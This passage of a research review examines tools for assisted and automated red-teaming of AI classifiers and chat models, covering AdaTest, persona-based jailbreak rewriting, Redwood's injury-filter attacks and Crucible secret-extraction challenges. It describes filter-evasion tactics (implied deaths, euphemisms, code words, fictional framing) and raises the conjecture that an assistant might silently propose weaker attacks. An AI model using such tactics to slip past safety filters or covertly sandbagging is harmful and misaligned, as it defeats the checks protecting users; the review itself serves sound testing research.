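In the first round, GPT-3 proposes similar sentences, and the classifier wrongly labels "I am a racial minority" negative. GPT-3 also suggests "I am tired of being silenced", but the person leaves it out because it is in fact negative. The person then files the valid sentences under two new topics, race and immigration. The immigration topic has only borderline cases so far. In the second round, the person opens that topic, which focuses the next prompt on immigration. GPT-3 then proposes "I am an undocumented new hire", which the classifier also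 wrongly labels negative.

Numerical scores let the person make progress before anything fails. In one of the user studies, a participant testing how the same classifier handled negation accepted these suggestions in turn:

| Accepted suggestion | Classifier's confidence that it is positive |
|---|---|
| A bare statement that something isn't good | 0 |
| A milder complaint about pizza, beginning "I didn't think" | 0.28 |
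| A similar complaint about Thai escargot | 0.60 |
| "I didn't think the eggs were very good" | 0.94 |

The second sentence still passes, because the classifier chooses among three labels and a confidence of 0.28 can't be the highest of the three. If the tool had shown only passes and failures, the participant would have had no reason to prefer the second sentence to the first. As with word substitution, much of the advantage of showing confidence disappears when the target returns only text.

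The language model can also propose topics. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) describes a version for image classifiers in which GPT-3 lists, for example, conditions that would make a stop sign hard to see. The software combines these ideas with the topics that have produced the most failures so far, and the person chooses which resulting suggestions to explore.

### How much faster people found failures

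Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with two other ways of finding failures. One was CheckList, an earlier method in which people write sentence templates for software to fill in. The other was an interface where people type freely and see the target model's prediction after every keystroke.

| Participants | Target model | Baseline | Time | Result with AdaTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people with a background in machine learning and language processing | Sentiment classifier; GPT-2 completing sentences | CheckList | Eight tasks of 8 minutes | About 5 times as many failures per minute |
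| 24 people with no technical background | Classifier that flags toxic comments | Typing with live predictions | 5 minutes of typing, then 10 with AdaTest, for each of two topics | About 10 times as many failures per minute |
| One bilingual person with no technical background | Commercial translation system | Typing with live predictions | 20 minutes, divided between the tools | 32 failures, compared with 4 |
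| The same person | Commercial system that finds people's names in text | Typing with live predictions | 20 minutes, divided between the tools | 16 failures, compared with 0 |

The expert study is the strongest of these. Ribeiro and Lundberg gave CheckList a matching interface with live scores, randomised the order of the tools, and left invalid tests and near-duplicates out of the count. A participant found fewer failures with AdaTest only once, by a single test. But the CheckList baseline also assists users, so the fivefold gain doesn't show how AdaTest compares with a person writing tests without help.

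The second study does make that comparison, but everyone typed first and used AdaTest afterwards, so participants had already practised on the target. To estimate the effect of practice, Ribeiro and Lundberg measured how much people's results from typing improved between the first topic and the second. They found a 2.5-fold improvement, which they treat as a loose upper limit on that effect. Dividing the tenfold gain by 2.5 leaves at least a fourfold gain from the tool, close to the result for experts.

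These were also easy targets. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports that testers in earlier user studies found 0.6 to 2 failures a minute with AdaTest and 0.2 to 0.5 with CheckList. Even the slowest rate is 12 failures an hour, while unaided adversaries broke Redwood's original injury filter 3 times an hour. Testers could use any short sentence on the topic, and the classifiers had many weaknesses. For instance, "I really liked this place" was classified as positive, but "I really like this place" as neutral. A target with fewer weaknesses would handle more of the proposals correctly, and the gain could be quite different.

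The studies don't separate the effect of the language model from the effect of the loop, which runs the target on every proposal and feeds the results back. One case study suggests that the loop made a difference. A software company's team had already used CheckList and text generated by GPT-3 to improve a model that detects tasks in emails and meeting notes. Two members then spent an hour with AdaTest, which used the same GPT-3, and found many failures that the team hadn't known about, including some it believed it had fixed. But this was only one team, and another hour of testing by any method might also have found failures.

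### Testing a person's own hypotheses

AdaTest lets people steer its language model only by example. Someone who suspects that a classifier misreads sentences with a happy beginning and an unhappy ending has to write or collect several of them before the language model picks up the pattern. Rastogi and colleagues built AdaTest++ to let people ask for such sentences directly.

They first watched six researchers, who had each studied the social effects of algorithms for more than seven years, use a prototype to test a sentiment classifier. The researchers drew on what they knew of such models' weaknesses and formed hypotheses from the failures they saw. One found that the classifier labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and wondered whether any positive opening would have the same effect.

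Rastogi and colleagues turned these habits into five editable request templates. Users can request sentences in a chosen style about a chosen subject with one template, and have the language model fill a gap in a fixed sentence pattern with another. The tool also has a box for free-form requests, a diagram of all the topics with their pass and failure counts, and a "Not sure" label that sends doubtful tests to a separate folder.

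Six practitioners from a large technology company then tested models with AdaTest++ for 30 minutes each. Three looked for identity-based bias in Microsoft's sentiment classifier, and three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot. They saved an average of about 28 failures each in the first task and 20 in the second, and together they created topic folders covering 26 subjects. The table shows how they produced the failures.

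| Source of the failure | Sentiment classifier (average per person) | Question-answering bot (average per person) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Request for tests similar to saved ones | 11.6 | 5.0 |
| Template naming a style, subject or phrase | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| Template with a sentence pattern to fill | 0 | 6.0 |

The new templates produced 37% of the failures in both tasks, but participants used different templates for each. People looking for bias already had a list of subjects and asked for sentences about them. People testing the bot used sentence patterns to check hunches, such as whether it would supply a false proof of a well-known fact. GPT-3 both ran the bot and wrote the suggestions, so a language model can help people find its own failures.

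The study can't show whether the additions made people faster, because nobody worked without them. The overall rate of roughly 0.8 failures a minute is within the range for the original AdaTest, but participants in the earlier studies had narrower tasks and ready-made starting tests. Participants also judged their own results, and some of the failures are debatable. The instructions defined a failure as an answer that was very likely false, but the reported failures include the bot naming Radiohead as the best band, which is a matter of taste.

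### From categories to personas

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) studied suggestions for attacking current chat models, where a failure is a harmful reply. In their interface, the PersonaTeaming Playground, the adversary describes a persona, an imagined user with a certain background and motives. A language model rewrites standard test prompts as that persona might phrase them. The adversary can edit the results by hand or ask for ideas on how to develop them further.

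Eleven industry practitioners who evaluate generative AI tried three ways of rewriting prompts. They spent about 10 minutes working unaided, then 10 minutes with an earlier method that rewrites prompts according to a chosen category of harm and style of attack, and the last 30 minutes with rewrites based on personas. All 11 said the persona-based rewrites took directions they would not have thought of, although they had written the personas themselves.

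All participants edited the rewritten prompts further, and they often kept a suggestion's general framing while adding their own context. When the software suggested drawing on the persona's technical knowledge, one participant instead invented a professional under time pressure, which worked. Others read the suggestions only to get unstuck, without intending to follow them. Four participants changed the persona after seeing what the software produced from it.

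Deng and colleagues report that participants who made more edits to the rewritten prompts had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). They suggest that further editing is a better use of time than writing more personas. That may be right, but the session had a fixed length, so writing personas left less time for attacking. People also have good reason to keep editing a prompt that is starting to work. The counts of successful attacks may also be wrong, because Deng and colleagues use one participant as their example of no successes but elsewhere describe that person's successful attack. With 11 participants, one wrong count could noticeably change the correlations.

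The order of the sessions rules out any claim about speed, because everyone worked unaided first and with personas last. By the final session, participants had practised for 20 minutes, had seen a catalogue of attack styles and might have been tired. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects from the effect of the tool. The last session was also three times as long as the first, so a raw count of successes would favour it. Participants averaged 4.5 manual rewrites in the unaided session and 5.8 in the persona session, a much slower pace, but in the persona session they were also writing personas and reading output. To make such figures interpretable, a study would need half of its participants to start with personas.

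In a test without human participants, the persona method raised the average attack success rate against six models from 15.3% to 22.3% when the software generated personas of red-teaming experts. GPT-4o wrote the attacks, judged the replies and was one of the six targets, so people should check some of its verdicts.

### Controlled trials with recent models

The shopping-assistant study by Park and colleagues is the closest thing to a controlled trial of this kind of help with a recent model, although it tested several aids together. The students often accepted the software's verdicts and draft reports with little change, while Deng's practitioners kept reworking the attacks they received. Users can immediately test a suggested attack against the target and see its weaknesses, but they have no such test to expose a wrong verdict or a poor report, and accepting one saves work.

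Research on red teaming now concentrates on automation. Of the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 38 relied on people and 190 were automated. Their own experiment used simulated attackers, but it is relevant to anyone instructing a model to propose attacks. The attacking model's first drafts failed, and it produced useful attacks only after an automatic procedure had revised the drafts against the target. The attacker then did better when its instructions named a broad area of harm or one very specific harm than when they named something in between. A person writing such instructions could try both extremes.

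### Question writers with a chatbot at hand

People can also get suggestions from a general chatbot outside the study's software. In *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge*, Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber (2024) asked 12 teams to write trivia questions that people could answer and machines could not. Their interface showed the answers of two small language models and the passages a search system retrieved, so that writers could see why a question had failed to fool the machines. ChatGPT was too slow to include in the interface, but the researchers knew that writers were using it anyway.

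The teams wrote 399 questions, and the researchers edited 184 of them for a competition between eight human teams and four machines. They estimated that 39% of the questions were hard only for machines and 36% were hard for both machines and people, so nearly half of the questions that were hard for machines were hard for people too. Some of these were simply difficult, but others were too vague for anyone to answer, such as one about a 1987 song with a line that rhymes with "ketchup". Experienced trivia writers produced acceptable questions 57% of the time, compared with 38% for college students.

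To distinguish difficult questions from vague ones, Sung and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the probability that a player answers a question correctly as:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

Here β is the player's skill, θ is the question's difficulty, and γ is its discriminability, which measures how much skill helps. If γ is near zero, strong players do hardly better than weak ones, which suggests that the question is flawed. A developer could use γ to screen apparent failures when many people have answered each one, but the method worked only weakly here. The highest γ for any question was 0.193. Since skill and difficulty both range from −1 to 1, the formula gives the strongest possible player at most a 60% chance on that question and the weakest at least 40%.

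Sung and colleagues say that language models encouraged vague questions, but their study can't show how. ChatGPT may have drafted vague questions that writers accepted, or writers may have turned to vague questions because the machines had become harder to beat. No group worked without a chatbot, so the study also can't show whether chatbots made writing faster.

### Problems that researchers have observed

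Wrong labels are a particular danger when software ranks proposed tests by how badly the target does on them. Suppose a language model proposes 100 tests and mislabels 10 of them, and the target errs on 4% of inputs. The 90 sound tests yield about 3.6 real failures. On the other 10, the target's correct answers look like failures, producing about 9.6 false ones. Almost three-quarters of the tests at the top of the list would be mislabelled. If the person reviewing them caught nine in ten of the mislabelled tests, about a fifth of the accepted failures would still be false. With the same review and a better target that errs on only 1% of inputs, about half of the accepted failures would be false.

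People make more of these mistakes when they judge on behalf of others. In Ribeiro and Lundberg's study of the toxicity classifier, participants looked for acceptable political comments that the classifier would flag, first for one side of politics and then for the other. Additional raters checked whether people on the relevant side would find each comment appropriate to post. They agreed that it was appropriate about half as often when the participant had been imitating the opposing side. Personas may create the same problem, since one of Deng's participants said that most of the rewritten prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group. Validators from the group could catch this.

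Rastogi and colleagues also saw participants look only for evidence that supported their hypotheses. One asked for sentences showing bias against Mormons but never tested neutral sentences about Mormons, so they couldn't tell whether mentioning Mormons caused the failures. Two others, who suspected the bot was bad at arithmetic, didn't save the sums it got right. A tool could reduce this by automatically adding a matched comparison to each request and displaying the passes next to the failures.

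Some participants had a hunch but couldn't phrase it as a request. One of them said there was "a goldmine in here somewhere." Others spent time sorting saved tests into subtopics and gave up without a satisfactory result. Participants used the templates more in the second half of the session, so practice probably helps. A half-hour study may therefore understate the value of a tool that depends on well-written requests.

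The person and the language model can also stop finding new failures while the target still has some. Ribeiro and Lundberg retrained a model that detects duplicate questions until they found it difficult to produce new failures with AdaTest. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) reports that a rival tool, CoDev, then quickly found about five further kinds of failure for each concept they had tried to fix. The comparison comes from CoDev's developers, but the result is plausible because AdaTest proposes variations on what the person has already accepted, so it may miss failures that look nothing like them. A developer should start again from different examples before taking a lack of new failures as a sign that the model is sound.

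### Problems that remain conjecture

An adversary might fixate on the first proposal and stop thinking of alternatives. Six of Park's students described being drawn into the style of the suggestions. This is some evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that the first proposal influences people more than the others. Researchers could test this by shuffling the order of the proposals and checking whether people's later attacks resemble whichever came first. They could also ask half of the adversaries to write down an idea of their own before seeing any proposals.

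The assisting model might also refuse to write adversarial text. This was unlikely to matter in the AdaTest studies, where most tests were ordinary sentences about restaurants, jobs or beliefs. Refusals are more likely when the task is to get a chatbot to produce something harmful, because developers train current models to decline such requests. Feffer and colleagues found that designers of automated attackers often tell the model that no ethical constraints apply, which suggests that they expect refusals. The user studies discussed here did not measure how often refusals occur or how much time they take up.

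If the assistant openly refuses to propose an attack, the adversary knows to write it unaided. It would be worse if the assistant proposed milder attacks without saying so, because the adversary might conclude that the target is safe when the attacks were just weak. Developers can record refusals by topic and have people write some attacks unaided in every topic, so that the assistant's limits don't determine what gets tested.

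Weak suggestions might also take more time to read than they save. AdaTest limits reading time by showing only the top few proposals, but researchers haven't measured this time separately. If a suggestion takes 8 seconds to read and one in ten exposes a failure, finding a failure takes 80 seconds of reading. At the rates that Rastogi and colleagues give for CheckList, a person needs 120 to 300 seconds to find a failure. Suggestions would then stop saving time once fewer than about 3% to 7% of them exposed one. A tool could record the share of suggestions people read that lead to a confirmed failure, and stop offering suggestions on topics where that share falls below this level.

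## Checking whether assistance narrows the failures found

Software can help adversaries find more failures per hour while leading them all to use the same few tactics. Redwood's contractors repeated simple tactics while using its tool, but their instructions, their pay and the way Redwood ran the project could also explain this. Researchers need to measure variety as well as speed to tell these causes apart.

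### Ways to measure variety

Word overlap is the easiest measure to compute. Deng and colleagues subtract the word overlap among a set's prompts from 1, so a set with less repetition scores higher. The score doesn't reflect how an attack works. Suppose two adversaries want to get a description of a death past an injury filter. One writes "The paramedic said there was no need to hurry" and the other writes "Nobody laid a place for Marta at dinner any more." The sentences share no words, but both use the same method, which is to imply the death instead of stating it.

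A sentence encoder comes closer to comparing meanings. It represents each whole text as a single embedding and gives similar texts similar embeddings. The usual distance between two embeddings a and b is:

cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

For a = (1, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6), the distance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The spread of a set is the average distance over all pairs. Spread also depends on the subject and length of the texts, so texts that apply one tactic to a shipwreck, a hospital and a duel can look more varied than texts that apply three tactics to the same duel.

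People can avoid this problem by reading the breaks and sorting them by tactic. A simple count of tactics has a different weakness, because it treats a tactic that appears once the same as one that appears 28 times. The effective number of tactics takes account of how evenly the breaks are spread. If pₖ is the share of breaks that use tactic k, then:

effective number of tactics = 1 / Σ pₖ²

The sum is the probability that two breaks picked at random with replacement use the same tactic. If breaks are spread evenly over ten tactics, that probability is 1 in 10 and the effective number is 10.

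Both numbers depend on how finely people divide the tactics. Ziegler and colleagues published one randomly chosen assisted rewrite for each of their four filters. In the first, a woman texts that she has "lost" a pregnancy. In the second, a message about snow is an agreed signal that a man has been wounded. The third describes a man in bed, attached by thick cords to a care machine. In the fourth, a character who has just slit a throat says that she copied what somebody else did yesterday. Labeling all four "implied injury" gives an effective number of 1, while separating them into euphemism, code, medical equipment and reference to a past event gives 4. Researchers should therefore settle the list of tactics using a trial batch, and the people applying it should not be told which breaks came from assisted adversaries.

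Severity needs a separate measure, because a varied set of failures could include ten ways of hiding a bruise but no deaths. Redwood's 1-to-10 scale for severity and clarity would work here. The full distribution of ratings is more informative than the average, because a few severe failures may matter more than many mild ones.

### Equal hours and equal numbers of breaks

Suppose two equally large groups of adversaries attack the same model for the same number of hours.

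| | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks | 20 | 40 |
| How they are spread | 2 for each of 10 tactics | 28 for one tactic, 2 for each of 6 others |
| Number of tactics | 10 | 7 |
| Σ pₖ² | 10 × 0.1² = 0.10 | 0.7² + 6 × 0.05² = 0.505 |
| Effective number of tactics | 10 | 2.0 |

In the same number of hours, the assisted group finds twice as many breaks as the unaided group but uses three fewer tactics. This comparison understates the narrowing, because 40 breaks are more likely to include a rare tactic than 20 are. To compare equal numbers of breaks, the researchers can repeatedly draw 20 of the 40 assisted breaks at random. The probability that a draw misses both examples of a given rare tactic is (20 × 19) / (40 × 39), or 24%. The average draw therefore contains 1 + 6 × 0.76 = 5.5 tactics, compared with 10 for the unaided group.

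Comparing equal numbers of breaks shows how repetitive the assisted ones are, but comparing equal hours is better for deciding whether to use the tool. Suppose the assisted group found the same breaks as the unaided group, plus 20 more examples of one tactic. Its effective number would be only 3.1, even though it missed nothing and the developer could discard the surplus. Listing the tactics that only one group found also helps. If the assisted group found seven tactics, five of which the unaided group missed, that would be a good reason to use both methods.

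Researchers also need to measure each person's range separately from the group's. If ten unaided adversaries each use two tactics that nobody else in the group uses, the group covers 20 tactics. If a tool then leads all ten to use the same four tactics, each person's range doubles while the group's falls from 20 to 4. In the shopping-assistant study by Park and colleagues, individual averages alone would have overstated how much the software improved coverage, because the students as a group had already tried every tactic without it.

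### What Redwood's contractors found

Daniel Ziegler told Filan that the contractors used "a handful of different strategies" against the injury filter and that more almost certainly exist. He later wrote, as dmz, that many contractors found simple tactics and applied them repeatedly.

Surge AI describes two of the tactics its team used. One, which it calls logical misdirection, is to state what must happen to prevent an injury and then report that it didn't happen. In its example, a character has to press a button before a timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs, and the timer runs out. The other is to describe injuries poetically, so that blood becomes a wine-coloured wetness. Once the team had found a line of attack that worked, it could try related ones.

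That is a sensible way to produce many breaks, and it requires no software. Redwood's menu of replacement words is unlikely to have produced the misdirection tactic, which needs a whole scene. The menu could have helped more with the poetic descriptions, where an unusual word replaces an obvious one. Surge doesn't say which tactics its team found with the help of tools.

According to dmz, contractors mostly found borderline breaks like the rewrite about the slit throat, whose last sentence only hints that somebody else's throat was slit the day before. One of the researchers rated samples of ten breaks, and those against the more heavily trained filters tended to be less severe.

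The tool didn't prevent people from finding severe failures, since one of the researchers used it to get a description of an unambiguous death past the filter. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that the failures people find depend greatly on who is searching.

The researchers may not have searched more widely than the contractors, though. In that snippet a character's heart explodes, and in a later one by Nate Thomas, eyes explode. Both open with almost the same sentence about a couple enjoying the light and flowers, then obscure the death with talk of boats and spying. Thomas probably adapted the earlier snippet, so the two best-known blatant failures count as one tactic. They show that severe failures remained, but give little indication of how many kinds there were.

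### Other explanations for the repetition

Redwood's instructions explain much of the bias towards borderline injuries. Contractors had to lower the score as far as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and dmz says this naturally took them to the edge of the definition. The definition was also broad, and Ziegler told Filan that it would have been better to use a narrow definition for the failures that really mattered and a broader one for training. Under a narrow definition, many of the borderline rewrites would not have counted as breaks.

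Redwood also gave contractors little reason to look for new tactics. It updated the filter only once during the final round of collection, so a tactic that worked one day usually worked the next. Pay could have had a similar effect, since an adversary who earns the same for every break earns most by repeating the quickest tactic. This can't be checked for Redwood, because it hired labour through another company and had no figures for hourly pay.

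The violent starting snippets are another possible cause. Filan asked whether working from them left parts of the space unexplored. Ziegler agreed that the contractors hadn't explored it well, but he also saw a benefit in staying close to the stories the filter would be used on.

Some of the pattern may reflect the filter's real weaknesses. When Redwood labelled about 100,000 ordinary snippets, its four filters missed four injuries between them. The researchers judged only one of these to be clearly an injury. The others included a remark that somebody hadn't looked well and a suggestion that somebody should stay for a few nights. Nobody wrote these snippets to fool a filter, and no tool was involved, yet most were as indirect as the contractors' rewrites. Four cases are few, but they suggest that the filter was worst at recognising injuries that were only hinted at.

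To separate the tool's effect from these other causes, researchers would have to randomly assign people to work with or without it and compare how varied the confirmed failures they find are. The main experiments on assisted adversaries don't do this. Ziegler and colleagues compared how long assisted and unaided work took. Bartolo and colleagues randomly assigned workers, but judged them by speed, error rate and the performance of models trained on the questions. Park and colleagues counted tactics, but they included unsuccessful attacks.

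Redwood has published its handwritten attacks and its assisted rewrites, so researchers could label a few hundred of each by tactic and get a partial answer without hiring any adversaries. The two sets had different target models and starting points, so researchers couldn't attribute a difference to the tool alone. But if the assisted set were just as varied, there would be much less reason to worry that assistance narrows the failures found.

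### Whether help can widen the search

Suggestions might also give people ideas they would not have had alone. The best figures come from the automated part of the work by Deng and colleagues, in which a language model rewrote standard test prompts with or without a persona. The table gives averages over six target models.

| Persona used for rewriting | Diversity score (word overlap) | Attack success rate |
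|---|---|---|
| None | 0.592 | 15.3% |
| Political strategist | 0.553 | About 21% |
| Historical revisionist | 0.580 | 25.7% |
| Stay-at-home mother | 0.565 | 14.3% |
| Yoga instructor | 0.633 | 13.3% |
| Red-teaming experts generated during the search | 0.632 | 22.3% |
| Ordinary users generated during the search | 0.670 | 16.0% |

Three of the four fixed personas lowered the diversity score, while generating new personas during the search raised it by 7% or 13%. This fits the idea that a tool narrows the search if its suggestions always come from the same point of view and widens it if the point of view changes. But the score covers all the prompts, not just the successful ones, and it drops when a persona repeats its own vocabulary, so twenty prompts about election campaigns would score badly even if each used a different tactic.

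The successful prompts provide a little more evidence. Without personas, the words that distinguished successful prompts from unsuccessful ones were mostly about historical settings, which suggests that one tactic produced many of the successes. With generated expert personas, the distinctive words were more varied. No people took part in this test, and the user study of the interface didn't compare the range of people's attacks with and without help.

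How an assistant generates drafts also affects how varied they are. One common method, beam search, keeps only the most probable partial sentences as it adds each word, so the finished candidates are often nearly identical. Because beam search produced less varied questions, Bartolo and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which picks each word at random from the smallest group of likely words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, in this case 75%. All their assisted workers saw sampled drafts, so the experiment can't show how much this choice affected the failures they found. The effect on any one worker may have been small, because workers requested fewer than one draft per question on average.

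In Bowman and colleagues' test of assisted writing, pre-filled boxes seem to have made people rely less on stock phrases, but in Ross and colleagues' test, the tool's drafts sometimes repeated words more than experts' own edits did. Newer assistants could be more repetitive because most were trained on human feedback, which earlier research links to less diverse output. If so, adversaries who all consult the same assistant may receive similar ideas, even when each person finds them fresh.

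### Why a higher fooling rate doesn't show variety

Bartolo and colleagues describe the validated model error rate as "an indicator of the diversity" of the questions. This is plausible when people work unaided, because someone who fools a strong model often has to try several approaches. Once software can supply one approach that works, the error rate can rise without the questions becoming more diverse. Suppose 2 of 100 unaided questions fool the model, each with a different tactic, and 10 of 100 assisted questions fool it, all with the same tactic. Assistance has then raised the error rate fivefold while halving the number of successful tactics.

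In the experiment, some workers weren't trying to beat the target model but saw drafts that the software had chosen because they fooled it. The model's error rate on these workers' questions was 4.0%, more than twice the 1.9% for unaided workers who were trying to beat it. Yet a model trained on the assisted workers' questions did worse on unfamiliar datasets than one trained on the unaided workers' questions. This suggests that the assisted questions were harder but not more varied, although variety isn't the only thing that affects such scores.

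With the personas, too, a higher success rate did not mean more variety. The historical revisionist had the highest success rate of the seven conditions but a lower diversity score than using no persona. The generated ordinary users had the highest diversity score but succeeded only slightly more often than the baseline.

### Narrowing in an automatic attacker

Narrowing is easier to observe in a program, which can write thousands of attacks under fixed conditions. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a language model with 14 billion parameters to attack a smaller one, in three separate runs of 12 rounds. The attacker earned a reward only when an attack succeeded. In each round, the attacker trained twice, and then the smaller model trained to refuse the attacks that had worked.

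To measure variety, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava calculated the average cosine distance between attacks on the same request and divided the total by the total for the untrained attacker:

diversity retained = Σ d(trained) / Σ d(untrained)

Here d is the average distance for one request, and the sums cover every request for which both attackers produced usable attacks. By round 12, the three runs retained 63%, 61% and 63% of the original spread. Over the same period, the share of first attempts that succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

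Part of that loss comes from the measure. The encoder tended to place longer attacks closer together, and in two of the runs the attacks roughly doubled in length. Among attacks of similar length, the loss was 28% to 32%. This comparison is still imperfect because the group with the longest attacks had no upper limit on length.

Tava's experiment had no comparison arm, such as an attacker rewarded for novelty or one trained against a fixed defender, so the results can't show whether the reward, the changing defender or the training method caused the narrowing. Tava had also seen the decline in interim results before deciding to stop after round 12, so the published uncertainty ranges are too narrow.

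Diversity took time to fall. In two of the runs the spread first rose, to 1.41 and 1.66 times its original level, and none of the runs met the criterion for reduced diversity at round 4 or round 8. People could also experiment at first and then settle on a tactic that works. A one-hour trial of a tool might therefore show a wider search even if a month of use would narrow it.

The choice of measure also mattered. A program labelled each successful attack with the most similar of seven described tactics. At the end of the first run, 79% of successes presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical, so the effective number of tactics was about 1.6. In the third run, four tactics accounted for 32%, 30%, 19% and 17% of successes, and the effective number was about 3.9. The two runs had retained almost the same share of their original spread, 0.64 and 0.62, so a developer who looked only at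 spread would have thought them equally narrow.

For all three runs combined, the effective number of tactics was 1.9 before training, 2.9 early in training and 2.3 at the end. The first figure is based on only 20 successes, too few to conclude that training increased the number of tactics. The labels are also rough, because they come from the same encoder as the spread and nobody checked them by hand.

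A program trained only to succeed is an imperfect model of a person, who can get bored or curious. It is most relevant where people have the same incentive, such as a fixed bonus for every failure they find.

### Remedies

Redwood's experience most directly suggests retraining the target model more often as a remedy. Partway through its first round, Redwood replaced the filter with one trained on some of the attacks collected so far, to make the attacks more diverse. It made a similar change during the assisted round. dmz later argued for many small batches, with retraining after each, so that a tactic would stop working before contractors had used it hundreds of times. Surge AI also expected its old strategies to fail against an updated filter.

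Redwood didn't measure whether either replacement increased the range of attacks. Experiments with repeated retraining, such as the one by Wallace and colleagues, show that people fool the newer models less often, but this doesn't prove that people have switched to new tactics, since they may be putting more effort into the old ones. Tava's attacker used a narrower range of attacks over time even though its opponent changed after every round. The range might have narrowed even more against an unchanged opponent, which wasn't tested, but frequent retraining didn't prevent the narrowing.

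A tool could also rotate its suggestion rules, for example by ranking drafts by likelihood one day and by failure the next. The closest evidence that this would help is that generated personas scored higher on diversity than most fixed ones. However, those scores come from an automatic search and concern the content of suggestions, not how they are ranked. Bartolo and colleagues tried several ranking rules, but with different workers, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when the same person switches between rules. A developer could test this by rotating the rules for half of the adversaries and comparing the two groups' tactics.

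Unaided work would give people a chance to develop ideas that the software doesn't suggest. It should come before assisted work as well as after it, because one of Park's students felt drawn into the style of the suggestions even when writing alone. Replacing one assisted hour in five with an unaided one would reduce the number of breaks by about 7% at the speeds Redwood measured against its original filter, and by about 17% with the most productive question-writing assistant. Even if unaided periods don't increase variety, they produce a list of tactics to check the assisted breaks against.

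Paying more for new tactics reduces the incentive to repeat old ones. Suppose the first break with a tactic earns $1, the second 50 cents, the third 33 cents, and so on. An adversary who found 28 breaks with one tactic would earn $3.93, while one who found two breaks with each of ten tactics would earn $15. Someone has to decide what counts as new, and adversaries will have a reason to present small variations as new tactics. The payments also shouldn't fall too quickly, because retraining may need many examples of each tactic.

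Tava cites three automatic methods that reward novelty: one gives the attacker a bonus for curiosity, one searches for attacks that are both effective and different, and one rewards attacks for differing from past attempts. The experiment with the narrowing attacker didn't include such a reward, so it doesn't show whether one would have prevented the narrowing. For human adversaries, dmz proposed basing pay on the severity of the failures they find, which would draw people away from borderline cases but could still lead them all to the same severe one. Redwood had not tried this at the time.

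## Dividing the search between people and automatic attackers

Finding model failures requires choosing a tactic, writing attacks and judging the results. A team can do all of this by hand, automate all of it, or divide the work between people and a program.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tactic | Who writes the attacks | Who judges the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided person | Person | Person | People |
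| Person with suggestions | Person, with ideas from software | Both | People |
| Software varies a person's break | Person | Software | People, or an automatic check |
| Software searches, people judge | Software | Software | People |
| Agent runs a campaign | Software, within goals a person sets | Software | A program, then a person |
| Automatic attacker | Software | Software | A program |

An adversary might discover that the injury filter misses a death when the text implies it only by mentioning an empty place at dinner. The adversary can keep writing such snippets or ask a language model for fifty versions with different families and settings. The team could also have a program look for tactics and have people read whatever gets past the filter. If an agent (a language model that can operate other software) runs the campaign, a person only describes the goal and reviews the findings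 at the end.

Saliency displays, word menus and tools that propose attacks belong in the second row, because a person still decides on each attack. In the lower rows, software produces far more attacks per hour, so the team depends more on the people or software that judge them.

### Manual and automated attacks on Crucible

The largest comparison of manual and automated attacks comes from Crucible, a free website run by the security company Dreadnode. In most of its challenges, users try to make a language model reveal a secret or carry out a forbidden action. They can type messages into a chat page or write a program to send them. Crucible automatically checks whether they succeeded.

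*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Most of the target models were older or fairly small, such as GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Each user's work on a challenge counts as one case in the results.

| How the user attacked the challenge | Cases | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | About 6,300 | 47.6% |
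| With programs only | 160 | 76.9% |
| With both | 187 | 63.1% |
| With any automation (the two rows above combined) | 347 | 69.5% |

These percentages are much higher than the 1.97% success rate per attempt because most users who solved a challenge failed many times first. The study also reports that 5.2% of users used automation, but that figure seems to describe cases, not users, since 347 is 5.2% of all cases.

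Users chose their own method, so the gap between 47.6% and 69.5% doesn't measure how much automation helped. People who can write an attack program probably know more about language models than the average visitor, and they have already decided to put in some effort. The median user made 18 attempts in total and tried two challenges. Someone who typed three messages and left counts as a manual failure, and the researchers automatically labelled most such short visits as manual.

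Automated sessions were also much longer. Manual sessions averaged 8 attempts. The study's reported average for automated sessions is 472.5, but 868 sessions of that length would total about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the data. Subtracting the manual attempts from the total in the data leaves about 72 per automated session, which is still about nine times the manual average.

The choice of challenges explains little of the gap. Based on the study's success rates for each challenge, manual users would have succeeded an estimated 48% of the time, almost exactly their actual rate, if they had attempted the same mix of challenges that people automated. The gap must therefore come from differences between the people, from their persistence, or from automation itself, and the data can't separate these.

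The study's other main finding is that successful manual attempts were 5.2 times faster at the median than automated ones. However, it reports medians of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, which give a ratio of 7.7. Neither ratio shows which method is faster, because people rarely automate easy challenges. Timing also started at the first message, so the figures exclude earlier programming but include breaks, even days spent away from the site.

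The researchers suggest that people should find promising strategies and programs should try variations of them. This is plausible, but their data neither support it nor count against it. Users who combined manual attempts with programs solved fewer challenges than those who used only programs, but many users probably turned to a program after failing by hand, which would leave the harder cases in the combined group.

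The solving times don't fit a simple split in which people are better at creative challenges and programs at systematic ones. On challenges that the researchers classed as systematic exploration, manual solutions were faster by a median of 13 minutes. On challenges that connected the model to a database or other software, automated solutions were faster by 12 minutes. Neither difference is reliable, because many challenges had only a handful of automated solutions.

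Two published sessions show what automatic attackers and people can each add. In one, a program made 614 attempts to get a hidden table out of a database, varying the wording of its queries until the last one worked. Few people would continue after 613 failures. In the other, a person got a secret in 12 attempts by presenting the request as a guessing game. A language model could also generate this tactic, so the example doesn't show that it requires a person.

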